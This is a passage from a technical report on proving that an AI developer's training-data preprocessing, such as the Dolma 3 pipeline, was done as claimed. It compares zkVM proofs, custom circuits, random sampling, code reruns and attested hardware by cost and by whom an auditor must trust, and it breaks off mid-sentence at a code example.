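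Proving adds a smaller percentage to the cost of training larger models, because training cost grows with the number of parameters while proving cost depends only on the data. At 10 million cycles per second, the two costs are equal for a model that uses about 310 billion parameters per token. With ten times as many parameters and the same data, the proof would add about 10% to the training bill. A company that spends a billion dollars on training could prove a crawl of Dolma 3's size for 1.4% of that. It could also train several models on the same corpus and pay for the proof once.

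The risk of repeating the work could change this calculation, because proofs of an old guest program do not cover a corrected one. Defenwcyke had to restart from the first Bitcoin block four times in three days because reviews led to code changes. Proving the entire blockchain would take about 17 GPU-years, so Defenwcyke is waiting for outside reviewers before renting many GPUs. At the faster assumed speed, the Dolma 3 pipeline would take about 810 GPU-years, and a bug found near the end could mean paying for all of them again.

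Once the digests are public, the developer can also save money by delaying the proof while prices are falling. If proving prices halved before the developer began, the same proof would cost $7 million instead of $14 million, plus the cost of storing the raw text in the meantime.

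## Choosing between the zkVM, precompiles and custom circuits

The $14 million estimate for the Dolma 3 pipeline is for a guest that does almost everything in ordinary RISC-V instructions and uses a precompile only for SHA-256. A developer could lower that cost by moving more of the work into circuits. But circuits take longer to write than Rust, the auditor has to check them, and a change to the pipeline can make them useless.

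### From plain code to a custom circuit

Plain guest code is the easiest to change. If a filter gets a new rule, the developer recompiles the guest and publishes a new program identifier, and the auditor reads the changed lines of Rust.

Better compilers can speed up a zkVM even without precompiles. Alt points out in *Faster zkVM proofs via WebAssembly and crush* that RISC-V has only 32 registers, so compiled programs keep moving values to memory and back, which takes a lot of work to prove. Alt's company, powdr, starts instead from WebAssembly, a portable program format, and gives each function as many registers as it needs. On an RTX 4090 without precompiles, 25,000 iterations of the Keccak hash took 76.7 seconds to prove, down from 120.8. An Ethereum block took 239 seconds, down from 348. The guest program's source code can stay the same, but the zkVM needs new circuits for calls, jumps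 and constants, and those need auditing.

Precompiles save more. According to Succinct, SP1's precompiles cut cycle counts five- to tenfold for many programs, mostly blockchain programs that rely heavily on hashes and signatures. But a precompile speeds up only the operation it was built for. *Benchmarks Report* (2026), an open comparison of 15 proof systems on an Apple M1 computer, tested Miden, a zkVM with a precompile for elliptic curves. Miden proved a signature check in 0.35 seconds with 36 megabytes of memory, but it needed 35.6 seconds and 11 gigabytes to prove the SHA-256 hash of a 2,048-byte message.

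A developer can also write a new precompile. This adds a table to the proof system, so an error in its constraints could let a dishonest prover give the guest a wrong result and still produce a proof that verifies. The auditor has to review those constraints and use a verifier built for the modified zkVM.

Software can generate precompiles automatically by finding a sequence of instructions that the guest often repeats and merging their constraints into one table. This avoids fetching each instruction and storing every intermediate value. powdr is still integrating this feature with its WebAssembly compiler.

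A custom circuit doesn't use the virtual machine. The developer has to write the constraints, the program that computes values satisfying them, and a link to the steps before and after the circuit. An OpenVM 2.0 guest can verify the circuit's proof, so the other steps can stay in Rust. With Groth16, every change to the circuit also requires a new setup ceremony.

| | Developer writes | Auditor also checks | After a change to the rule |
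|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guest code | Rust | the Rust | recompile |
| Existing precompile | Rust with a library call | the Rust | recompile |
| Generated precompile | Rust | the generator or its output | recompile and regenerate |
| New precompile | Rust and constraints | both, and the modified verifier | rewrite only if the operation changed |
| Custom circuit | constraints, a program to fill them, and links | all of these | rewrite and audit again |

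### One hash and one multiplication

SHA-256 processes a 64-byte block in 64 rounds that mostly rotate 32-bit words and combine them with XOR. The basic RISC-V instruction set has no rotate instruction, so each rotation takes two shifts and an OR. Each round takes about 40 instructions, and preparing the words for all 64 rounds takes about 1,200 more, so one block takes roughly 4,000 cycles in plain guest code.

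Once a circuit has split a word into bits, it can rotate the word by reading the bits in a different order, which adds no constraints. The XOR of two bits a and b is a + b − 2ab, which takes one multiplication. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who propose a way to verify AI training, estimate that a whole block takes about 7,500 constraints.

A precompile puts a circuit like this inside the zkVM. The guest passes it the block's address, and the precompile reads the block from memory and writes back the result. On RISC Zero this takes about 68 cycles per block, while plain code takes nearly 60 times as many.

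The other example is a floating-point multiply-accumulate, such as adding 1.5 × 2.5 to a running total of 4. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, stores 1.5 as 192/128 × 2^0 and 2.5 as 160/128 × 2^1. To multiply them, the program multiplies 192 by 160, which gives 30,720, and adds the exponents. The product is 3.75. The program then has to align the exponents of 3.75 and 4, add the two numbers and round.

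Emulated floating-point multiplication spends most of its instructions unpacking the numbers, testing for special cases such as infinity, and shifting digits into place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put this at about 1,000 cycles. In their proposed precompile, the host supplies the answer, and about 90 constraints check the product of the significands (for example, 192 × 160 = 30,720), the exponent and the rounding.

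For preprocessing, the developer can often avoid the problem without a new circuit by switching to integers, as with the language classifier.

### Cycles are not constraints

Cycle counts and constraint counts can't be compared directly, because a cycle produces a whole row of the trace, with many columns and lookups in other tables, whereas a single constraint may relate only a few values. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues nevertheless divide 1,000 cycles by 90 constraints, as if the precompile reduced the proving work by a factor of 11. By the same division, a SHA-256 circuit with 7,500 constraints would take nearly twice as much work to prove as plain code that runs in 4,000 cycles.

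The word "constraint" also has two meanings. In systems such as Groth16, the number of constraints grows with the computation. LambdaClass' *Why You Should Care About Benchmarks* explains that in trace-based systems the number of constraints stays fixed while the trace gets longer.

The number of trace cells (rows times columns) is a better measure. In Alt's four Keccak and Ethereum runs, the GPU proved between 424 and 478 million cells per second, although the largest trace had five times as many cells as the smallest. But cell counts are hard to compare across proof systems, so the safest test is to time how long each one takes to prove the same statement.

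### The same statements in different systems

Published benchmarks often compare provers on different tasks, types of proof or hardware. *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems* (Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak, 2026) benchmarks provers on six main workloads. Its framework runs each prover in its own container and checks that all of them prove the same public claim, even though the circuits and guest programs differ.

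Plonky3 and Winterfell, two libraries for building hash-based proofs of custom computations, had the lowest proving times and memory use on eight processor cores. Groth16 produced proofs of under a kilobyte. The zkVMs, RISC Zero and SP1, needed more memory and produced larger proofs. Wrapping a zkVM proof in Groth16 made it just as small but took a lot of computation. GPUs helped most on jobs large enough to spread out the fixed setup overhead.

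An auditor of a training corpus can easily download a few hundred kilobytes, so the small size of Groth16 proofs matters little. A developer who builds a custom circuit should probably start with a library like Plonky3.

*Benchmarks Report* gives figures for the SHA-256 hash of a 2,048-byte message. It did not test SP1.

| System | Type | Proving time | Memory | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
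| Binius | circuit | 0.10 s | 160 MB | none given |
| Spartan2 | circuit | 0.52 s | 1.9 GB | 47–77 KB |
| Expander | circuit | 0.54 s | 7 GB | none given |
| Ligetron | zkVM | about 5 s | 140 MB | 7.2 MB |
| Miden | zkVM | 35.6 s | 11.1 GB | 130 KB |

Binius uses a field in which addition is XOR, so it suits SHA-256 unusually well. On Poseidon2, Ligetron took 403 milliseconds and the circuit system Barretenberg took 385.

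RISC Zero's speed disadvantage also varies with the task. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (2025) compares it with four Groth16 tools on two benchmarks. In one, RISC Zero took 57 seconds and the fastest tool took 0.04 seconds, a factor of about 1,500. In the other, RISC Zero took 4.2 seconds and the fastest tool took 0.15 seconds, a factor of 28. The survey describes RISC Zero as several orders of magnitude slower, which is true only of the first result.

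### Claims that zkVMs match circuits

When Succinct launched SP1 in 2024, it claimed that SP1's performance was competitive with hand-written circuits and sometimes better. It based the claim on blockchain workloads, such as checking Merkle proofs in an Ethereum data format and running a light client, a program that follows another blockchain by verifying signatures on its blocks. Succinct compared SP1 with its own earlier circuits.

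Hashes and signatures make up most of these workloads, and SP1 has precompiles for both, so the comparison is largely between a circuit inside a zkVM and a circuit outside one. It provides little evidence about how a language classifier would perform in plain guest code. SP1 did beat the circuit on Merkle proofs. Succinct says this is because a program can skip work it doesn't need, while a circuit can't.

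Later research from the same company shows how much slower a general-purpose machine is than a specialized prover. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) presents a prover that handles only large batches of one fixed circuit, such as a hash function. On Succinct's blog, Rothblum puts Flock's overhead over computing a SHA-256 hash directly at about 170 times, compared with four to six orders of magnitude for zkVMs. The baseline doesn't use the laptop's dedicated SHA-256 instructions, which makes Flock's overhead look somewhat lower.

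Flock proves about 30,700 Keccak computations per second on one laptop core. Alt's faster run, which used plain code, reached about 330 iterations per second on a gaming GPU. Flock is a research prototype, and Succinct hopes to build its ideas into SP1. If that works, guests could get faster hashing without any effort from the developer.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a specialised prover that proves a reply came from a particular language model. A customer could use it to check that a provider hadn't substituted a cheaper model.

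Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The provider commits to the weights, which the proofs keep hidden, and later proves requests in batches. It loads the weights from ordinary memory one section at a time, so a single GPU is enough. FlashProve replaces the model's floating-point arithmetic with integers and uses tables for functions that are hard to express as polynomials.

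*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main measurements. One H100 proves about 110 tokens per second. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Speed depends on batching, so a single request is proved more slowly, at only 17 tokens per second according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

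FlashProve has considerable restrictions. Solberg (2026), who built a competing system, notes in *Sable* that FlashProve's window is limited to 1,024 tokens and that by default a proof checks only one token of the reply. The proof doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short is accepted as a complete, shorter reply. The integer model's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions. Anthropic has machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security, but it doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match.

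Solberg's own system has a similar overhead of 41 to 50 times on models with about 30 billion parameters. It checks the whole reply, including the sampling, but its proofs are larger and don't hide the weights.

There is little reason to expect text preprocessing to have an overhead as low as FlashProve's. If it did, proving the $1,200 of computing in the Dolma 3 estimate would cost about $100,000 instead of $14 million.

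### Why matrix results do not carry over to text

Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and a matrix product is much easier to check than to compute. Suppose the prover claims that A times B is C. The verifier picks a random vector r and compares A·(B·r) with C·r:

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22     r = (1, 10)
    3 4         7 8         43 50

B·r      =  (65, 87)
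A·(B·r)  =  (239, 543)
C·r      =  (239, 543)
```

If the 19 in C were 20, the last line would start with 240 and the check would fail. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the usual way takes 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes 50 million. Solberg's prover uses the sumcheck protocol, which exploits the same kind of structure.

For a sequence of 16,384 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter model does more than 500 trillion multiplications with its weights. Solberg's prover commits to only about 600 billion values for the whole computation, or about one for every 900 multiplications.

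Text processing has no comparable shortcut. A filter reads a character, compares it with something and branches on the result. Each branch depends on the one before it, and checking a random combination of them can't replace checking each one.

Comparisons are also awkward in a circuit, which usually proves that one number is at least as large as another by breaking their difference into bits. *Spain* (DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, 2026) counts k + 1 constraints for k-bit numbers, or 33 for a 32-bit comparison, which RISC-V does in one instruction. Lookups reduce the number of constraints but don't eliminate the extra work.

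Branching causes a different kind of waste in custom circuits. A guest can reject a 50-character page after checking its length and skip all the other filters. A custom circuit has a fixed shape, so it has to include every filter and leave room for the longest page it accepts. The developer can build several sizes of circuit and group pages by length, but each size adds testing and auditing work.

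In a zkVM, the host can already sort the records and supply the result as a hint, so the guest program only has to check it. A custom circuit might lower the computation needed for each check, but it can't reduce the number of records.

### Circuits for regular expressions and parsing

The nearest thing to a ready-made text circuit is one for regular expressions. ZK Email's *zk regex* compiles a pattern into a circuit through a finite-state machine. A machine that looks for "car" starts in state 0 and moves to state 3 when it has seen all three letters. On the text "a car" it takes these steps:

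```
letter       a        (space)    c        a        r
state     0 → 0     0 → 0     0 → 1    1 → 2    2 → 3   match
```

A custom circuit has to show that each step is in the state machine's transition table, which can take as little as one lookup per character. A zkVM guest program that uses the same table needs perhaps six to eight instructions per character. A circuit could therefore require much less proving work for a single fixed pattern, but a pipeline with hundreds of patterns would need a larger state machine or several passes.

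*Reef* (Angel, Ioannidis and colleagues) goes further and proves either that a committed document matches a pattern or that it doesn't. A filter needs both kinds of proof. Reef also supports lookahead, which GPT-2's splitting pattern requires. It saves time by skipping parts of a document that can't affect the result. Skipping would help less with a rule such as "this phrase appears nowhere", which usually requires reading every character.

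For structured data, *Coral* (Angel, Celi and colleagues) proves that a committed string follows a formal grammar, such as JSON's. This could be useful for crawl metadata. Web pages are harder because much real HTML breaks the grammar's rules and browsers repair it while parsing.

The published uses of these systems involve proving facts about private documents such as emails, DNA sequences and web responses. None of the three projects includes a circuit for fastText, MinHash or byte-pair encoding.

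### A break-even rule

A developer should specialise a step when the proving cost saved over the circuit's life exceeds the cost of building, auditing and revising it:

```
n × s  >  B + k × R
```

Here n is the number of corpora the developer will prove with the circuit, s is the saving per corpus, B is the cost of building the circuit and auditing it for the first time, k is the number of later revisions, and R is the cost of each revision.

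For example, suppose a circuit saves $600,000 per corpus, costs $1 million to build and audit, and needs a $300,000 revision before each later corpus. After two corpora it has saved $1.2 million and cost $1.3 million. It pays off with the third, when it has saved $1.8 million and cost $1.6 million. If proving prices halved at the start, the circuit would save only $300,000 per corpus, the same as the cost of each revision, and would never pay off.

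The saving can't exceed what the step costs now. The table lists this maximum for each step of the Dolma 3 estimate, at the two assumed GPU speeds and $2 per GPU-hour.

| Step | At 10 million cycles per second | At 1 million cycles per second |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | $7.7 million | $77 million |
| Other filters | $4.2 million | $42 million |
| Repeated-passage removal | $1.2 million | $12 million |
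| MinHash signatures | $1.0 million | $10 million |
| Hashing, with the precompile | $72,000 | $720,000 |
| Tokenization | $29,000 | $290,000 |
| Checking sorted lists | $21,000 | $210,000 |

If a new circuit costs $1 million, it can't recover that cost on a single corpus for any of the last three steps, even if proving with it were free.

### Hashing and tokenization

Hashing needs a precompile, but the developer should use an existing one. At 4,000 cycles per block, hashing in plain guest code would add about $4 million to the bill at the faster speed. The SHA-256 precompile reduces this to $72,000, or somewhat more if each precompile cycle takes longer to prove than an ordinary one.

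Flock might reduce the cost of hashing further. The pipeline hashes about 19 trillion blocks, which would take Flock about 125,000 core-hours at the speed it reaches on a laptop, or roughly $6,000 at 5 cents per core-hour. But the proof would still need to show that the text the guest filters is the same text that Flock hashed. This normally requires another commitment to the text, and so more hashing. A precompile avoids the problem because it reads the text directly from the guest's memory.

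Tokenization should stay in plain guest code because it already takes little computation with the table of distinct words, and a developer may change the vocabulary or splitting pattern for the next model.

### Language identification

Language identification has the largest potential speedup, so it is the best candidate for a circuit. Adding up 8,000 rows of 16 numbers takes more than two-thirds of its cycles, while the matrix multiplication that scores the 176 languages takes only about 4%.

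Before building a precompile or custom circuit, the developer should improve the plain code. On a 64-bit zkVM, the guest can store two of the model's numbers in each 64-bit word and add both with one instruction. If each number lies between −1 and 1, multiplying it by 65,536 and then adding 65,536 gives a value from 0 to 131,072. The total for 8,000 rows is then at most about 1.05 billion, which fits in 32 bits. The guest subtracts the offsets at the end. This halves the additions and saves about $2.7 million at the faster speed, with no new constraints to audit.

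A new precompile could then add a whole row to the running totals in one call. It could save at most another $2.7 million per corpus, so a $1 million precompile would pay for itself on the first corpus if it removed about 40% of the remaining cost of the additions. It would keep working after the developer retrained the classifier, as long as the rows still had 16 numbers.

A full custom circuit would also have to split the text into words and hash every fragment. These steps involve branching, XOR and arithmetic that wraps around at 2^32, so the extra saving would be smaller and the circuit much harder to maintain.

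### Deduplication and the remaining filters

Checking sorted lists for exact deduplication takes too little work to justify a custom circuit. The choice is less clear for MinHash. If its hash functions use multiplication and addition in the proof system's own field, a circuit can compute each hash with very few constraints. But the circuit must also check that no hash is smaller than the claimed minimum. A 500-word page with Dolma 3's 286 hash functions needs about 140,000 comparisons, or 4.6 million constraints if each comparison works bit by bit.

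Changing the algorithm might save more. One-permutation hashing, a variant of MinHash, hashes each word sequence only once, divides the hashes into ranges and keeps the smallest hash in each. This would remove most of the hashing, but it would change which pages the pipeline keeps, so the developer would have to use it in the real pipeline and check its accuracy.

Repeated-passage removal suits a custom circuit better than MinHash does, because the proof repeats one small check for every position in the sorted list, with little branching, and the rule rarely changes. A circuit could pay off on the first corpus at the slower speed, but at the faster speed it could save at most $1.2 million per corpus and would need several corpora to pay off.

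Accelerating the other filters could save a lot of proving work, but they are poor candidates for a hand-written circuit because they consist of many small rules that developers often adjust. A circuit for one regular expression would remove only a small part of that work, and the next version of the pipeline might not use that expression. Automatically generated precompiles, once mature, would suit these filters better because developers could regenerate them whenever the rules changed.

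## Proving a sample, rerunning the code, or attesting the hardware

Even with better circuits, proving the whole Dolma 3 pipeline would probably cost millions of dollars. An auditor who only needs to know that the developer didn't skip a step can ask for proofs of a random sample, which might cost a few thousand dollars. Instead of using proofs, the auditor could rerun the code or ask the developer to run it on a processor that signs a statement about what it ran.

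### Commit to everything, prove a sample

The developer first runs the pipeline normally and publishes the input root and output root of every batch. For filtering, the roots of 25 million batches of 10,000 pages each would take up about 1.6 gigabytes. The auditor can download them all and check that they combine into R_in and R_out, so the developer can't leave a batch out. The auditor then picks batches at random, and the developer proves only those. The developer can't repair a batch after it is picked, because its output root is already public.

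The developer must not know in advance which records will be checked. In the scheme that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe, the auditor commits to a secret random seed at the start and reveals it once the developer's commitments are final. The auditor's commitment also stops it from changing the seed later. If the developer can't produce the data for a chosen record, the auditor has to count that as a failure, because picking a replacement would let the developer hide a record by claiming to have lost it.

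Suppose a fraction f of the records are wrong and the auditor checks k of them. The chance that all k are correct is (1 − f)^k, so:

```
chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k
```

If 1% of the documents are wrong, 4,605 samples miss all of them with a probability of about 10^−20. If a fraction f of the documents is wrong, the auditor needs k ≈ ln(1/m) / f samples to keep the probability of missing them all at m. If one document in a million is wrong, a 99% chance of detecting an error requires ln(100) / 0.000001, or about 4.6 million, samples.

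| Share of records that are wrong | Samples for 99% detection | Samples for a 10^−20 chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 461 | 4,605 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,605 | 46,052 |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 46 million |

The number of batches to sample does not depend on the size of the corpus. Proving 4,605 filtering batches would cost about $2,200 at the faster GPU speed assumed earlier and $22,000 at the slower one, whether the crawl had 25 million batches or a billion. Proving all 25 million would cost $12 million to $119 million.

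### What a sample misses

Sampling is good at catching a skipped step. If the developer never ran the language filter, the first proof will almost certainly fail. If an old version of the filter processed 1% of the batches and made mistakes in each of them, 461 proofs will include at least one of those batches 99% of the time.

A small sample is unlikely to catch a few smuggled documents. If the developer slips ten forbidden pages into one batch, a sample of 4,605 batches has about a one in 5,500 chance of including that batch. Sampling individual pages instead of batches doesn't help much, because the auditor would have to check about 37% of the pages in the output for a 99% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

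Individual pages are still the better choice when the developer may have grouped its errors. If one page in a million is bad, about 1% of batches contain a bad page when the bad pages are scattered, but only one batch in a million does when the developer groups them together. The auditor can instead pick individual pages from the filter's output and require a proof that each one was in the input and passes the filter. The two Merkle paths add about 10,000 cycles to the roughly 850,000 needed to filter a page. Checking 4.6 million pages this way would cost $220 to $2,200.

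### Sampling for duplicates

A surviving duplicate involves two documents, and a random sample rarely contains both. Suppose the auditor samples 4.6 million of the 9.7 billion pages in the finished web text. If a million pages should have failed the filter, the sample will contain about 475 of them. If a million pairs of duplicates survived, the chance that the sample contains even one complete pair is about one in five.

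Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a similar problem with training records. A dishonest developer can join segments of different training runs and present them as one run. Only the joins are wrong, so a random sample will probably miss them. They suggest running a low-compute test on every segment.

The same remedy works for deduplication, because sorting brings the copies together and checking a sorted list takes little work. In the earlier estimate, proving the hash of every page and the check on every sorted list would cost about $93,000 at the faster speed. The developer can prove those parts in full, which covers exact duplicates. Near-duplicates also require MinHash signatures, which would cost about $1 million to prove. The auditor can sample these instead, since a wrong signature is a fault in a single document. The auditor would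 probably miss a developer who gave one page a false signature to protect it, but would catch one who computed 1% of the signatures wrongly.

### A proposal for training runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed using the same approach to verify the training of the largest models. Their protocol begins after preprocessing, with the Merkle root of the training data.

Before training, the developer publishes a digest that covers this root, the root of the model's initial weights, and a private description of the model and training procedure. To tie the description to a real computation, the developer proves one full training step on training examples that the auditor picks at random. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six tables of intermediate numbers in each layer at every step, and the developer publishes the roots in a chain.

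The developer makes all these commitments itself, so it could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. To prevent this, the auditor installs a device on the cables between the machines to hash the traffic independently.

Once the chain is final, the auditor reveals the seed that selects the steps to check. The developer reloads the weights for a selected step and repeats the computation on ordinary GPUs, outside the zkVM. The guest receives the results as hints, opens a random selection of them against the published roots, and checks the arithmetic that connects them.

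For example, the matrix product in the previous section had 19 in its top left corner. To check that entry, the guest needs only the row (1, 2) and the column (5, 7), because 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. In a model with 405 billion parameters, one product can have 33 million entries, and the guest checks 4,605 of them. The quicker random-vector test would reject honestly computed results here, because it adds the numbers in a different order and floating-point rounding changes the total.

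Text filters lack this structure too, so preprocessing can borrow the sampling of records from this proposal but not the sampling of arithmetic.

### Claims about what the data contains

The proposal also covers claims about the data itself, such as "a public classifier flags less than 2% of the documents". The developer opens random documents from the committed dataset, and the guest runs the classifier on them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then limits how far the sample can be from the whole. For a margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence, the number of documents is:

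```
k = ln(100) / (2 × 0.01²)  ≈  23,000
```

If the classifier flags 0.5% of the sample, the auditor can be 99% confident that it would flag less than 1.5% of the corpus. Running a classifier as small as the earlier integer language model on the whole sample would take about 13 billion cycles. Proving that run would cost less than a dollar at the faster speed and about $7 at the slower one.

Proving a sample may give the most assurance for the computation it takes, but it tests only the finished corpus, while a proof of preprocessing shows how the developer produced it. It also can't establish that a corpus contains nothing forbidden. If the classifier flags none of the 23,000 sampled documents, up to 0.02% of the corpus could still be forbidden, which for Dolma 3 would be nearly two million web pages. And because the classifier is public, the developer can look for forbidden documents that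 it fails to flag.

The protocol would also help detect the hidden folder of pirated books, which a proof of preprocessing can't do. If the developer trains on α times as much data as it committed to, some steps use examples that are not under the published root, and Q random checks find one with probability 1 − α^(−Q). A 99% chance of detection takes seven checks if the developer trains on twice the declared data, 49 if it trains on 10% more, and about 4,600 if the hidden folder adds only 0.1%.

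### Costs, caveats and the earlier verdict

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with a training budget of $100 million.

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the GPU arithmetic repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | measured on a model with 7 billion parameters |
| Hashing during training | $0.5–1.5 million | assumes optimised code that does not exist yet |
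| About 10,600 challenges | $326,000 | assumed proving speed |
| Total | $2–10 million | |

They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, by mid-2029, and special verification chips in six to ten years.

The paper acknowledges that most of these figures are estimates. Its proving speed of a million constraints per second per GPU may be optimistic, and one floating-point operation could require 50 to 150 constraints. The paper gives a hashing overhead of 1.6% to 3.3% for one version of the code but uses 0.5% to 1.5% in the total.

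The paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. If such a proof is infeasible, the protocol needs a new design. The protocol also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts architectures, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token, though many leading models use both.

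Like other sampling methods, the protocol is likely to miss rare errors. If 1% of the steps are wrong, checking 1,000 steps misses them all about once in 23,000 attempts. If only one step out of 100,000 is wrong, checking 1,000 steps catches it just 1% of the time. The paper calls this level of assurance "detection-grade".

One of its authors is now looking for ways to make such protocols affordable. The Manifund funding application, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), says the most likely failure is finding only protocols that are robust but too expensive, or affordable but open to attack.

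According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues earlier reported an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times for proofs of training and judged such proofs impractical at the largest scale. More recent measurements are lower but still high. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving one fine-tuning step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

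The proposal is consistent with the earlier judgement, because it doesn't try to prove every step. By its estimate, one full-step proof would cost about $14,000, even with sampling inside the step, so proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. The proposal does make it plausible to get statistical evidence about a training run at a reasonable price. The case for sampling is stronger for preprocessing, because existing zkVMs can already run a text filter and the developer doesn't first have to work out how to prove backpropagation.

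### Running the code again

An auditor who can see the data doesn't need a zkVM. They can compile the published source, run it on the committed input and compare the output root with R_out. This works if the pipeline produces the same bytes every time, which a zkVM guest must do anyway. The developer can keep its original Python instead of porting the code to RISC-V.

Rerunning the code takes no more computation than the original job, which costs roughly $1,200 to $12,000 for Dolma 3. The auditor can therefore afford a full rerun, which would find the ten smuggled pages that a sample would miss. The raw text is about 760 terabytes, which takes a week to copy at 10 gigabits per second. If that is too much, the auditor can rerun a sample of 4,605 batches, which is about 140 gigabytes and takes one processor core less than four hours.

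The auditor has to trust only their own computers and the hash function, but a rerun leaves no proof that others can check, so everyone else has to trust the auditor. Several parties can reduce this dependence by running the same code and having a referee settle any disagreement. Xia and colleagues note that this needs only one honest party. With a published root for every batch, the referee would have to rerun only the disputed batches.

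The main obstacle is confidentiality, because a commercial developer may refuse to hand over its corpus, and its licences may forbid it. Baker and colleagues suggest using a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have inspected and secured. The cluster would take in the developer's data and release only a short verdict. They list building such clusters as work still to be done.

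They also warn that dishonest code could load precomputed results from the data instead of calculating them. In a text pipeline, a filter might let through any page that contains a secret phrase. A rerun, a zkVM and attested hardware would all reproduce this exception exactly, so the auditor still has to read the code.

Evidence from training suggests that sampled rerunning works at scale. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a quick fingerprint of the model's weights at every update and replay a few updates to check them. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training take at most 1.19 times as long. The weak point of their practical version is that the program that signs the records runs on the trainer's own machines, protected only by obfuscated code, and the security argument assumes that the trainer can't forge its behaviour. A zkVM could replace the obfuscated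 program but would be slower.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively recommends rerunning for now, by evaluating randomly sampled records on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment can attest a build, and it can also run a whole preprocessing pipeline in encrypted memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. The hardware measures the software when it starts and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote auditor then checks the signature and whether the measurement matches the expected software.

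*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to attest preprocessing. A program hashes the input dataset, processes it and hashes the output, and the processor signs both hashes and the software's identity. The auditor gets nearly the same statement as a zkVM would provide, without seeing the data.

The overhead is tiny by comparison. Preprocessing a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of novels, took 237.7 seconds with attestation and 236.7 without when the dataset fitted in protected memory. When the program read records from disk on demand, attestation raised the time from 236 to 379 seconds, an increase of 60%. (The paper gives 37.64% because it divides the extra time by the new total.) Nearly all of the increase came from an order-independent multiset hash. Training needs such a hash because it reads records in random order, but a filter can read them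 in sequence and use an ordinary Merkle tree. Neither comparison includes the overhead of the secure environment itself.

The difficulty with hardware attestation is that the auditor has to trust other parties. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the security of AMD's version depends on AMD and on whoever physically hosts the machine. If the developer runs the pipeline in its own data centre, the auditor has to trust the party it is checking. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and most side-channel leaks from their analysis.

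These attacks are practical. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two from 2025 that extract secrets from protected memory. Both need direct access to the machine, which is harder to get in a guarded data centre. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack that needs only software. It recovers the secret behind the signing keys of AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors, and someone with that secret could sign a false statement about what a processor ran. Baker and colleagues expected current versions of this technology to be hackable.

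### Which route suits which auditor

The developer can publish the same commitments for every route, so it doesn't have to choose a route before training. The table uses the earlier cost estimates for Dolma 3.

| | Whom the auditor must trust | Who sees the data | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkVM proof of everything | the zkVM's developers | the developer and any hired prover | $14–142 million |
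| zkVM proofs of sampled filtering | the zkVM's developers | the developer and any hired prover | $2,200–22,000 |
| Full rerun | nobody else | the developer and the auditor | $1,200–12,000 |
| Attested hardware | the chip maker and the machine's host | the developer | 0.4% to 60% more running time |

A regulator with a legal right to inspect the data should rerun the code. Rerunning it costs the least, covers every page, and lets the regulator read both the documents the filter kept and those it dropped.

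A newspaper is unlikely to get that access, and it can't learn from a sample whether a few of its articles are in the corpus. But it could ask for a complete proof of one narrow claim, such as that no page in the final web text comes from its site. If hashing a page and looking up its address takes about 4,300 cycles, checking all 9.7 billion pages would cost $2,300 to $23,000. The proof wouldn't rule out copies of its articles from other sites. For broader claims, such as that the developer applied its quality filter throughout, proofs of a sample would be enough.

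Attested hardware may be enough for a company that buys a model and wants routine assurance, if an independent cloud provider hosts the machines. Such a provider has little reason to attack its own hardware on the developer's behalf.

Rival governments are the hardest case. Neither would want to rely on chips from the other's suppliers, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that dependence on a few manufacturers makes attested hardware a poor basis for an international agreement. Neither government would have to rely on the other's machines if they reran the code in a jointly secured cluster. If they can't agree on a cluster, they could use zkVM proofs, which each could check on its own computers.

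## Checking a proof and the software that made it

Checking the final proof takes an auditor's computer a fraction of a second. Most of the auditor's work is making sure that the proof is about the right program and the right data, and that the verifier would have rejected a false proof.

### Rebuild the guest

The auditor first compiles the published source with the declared compiler image and compares the resulting program identifier with h, which the developer published before the processing run. The auditor then gives the verifier the identifier from this rebuild, not a copy that arrived with the proof.

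Without this step, the developer could submit a proof for a guest that filters nothing:

```
read c, R_in and R_out from the host
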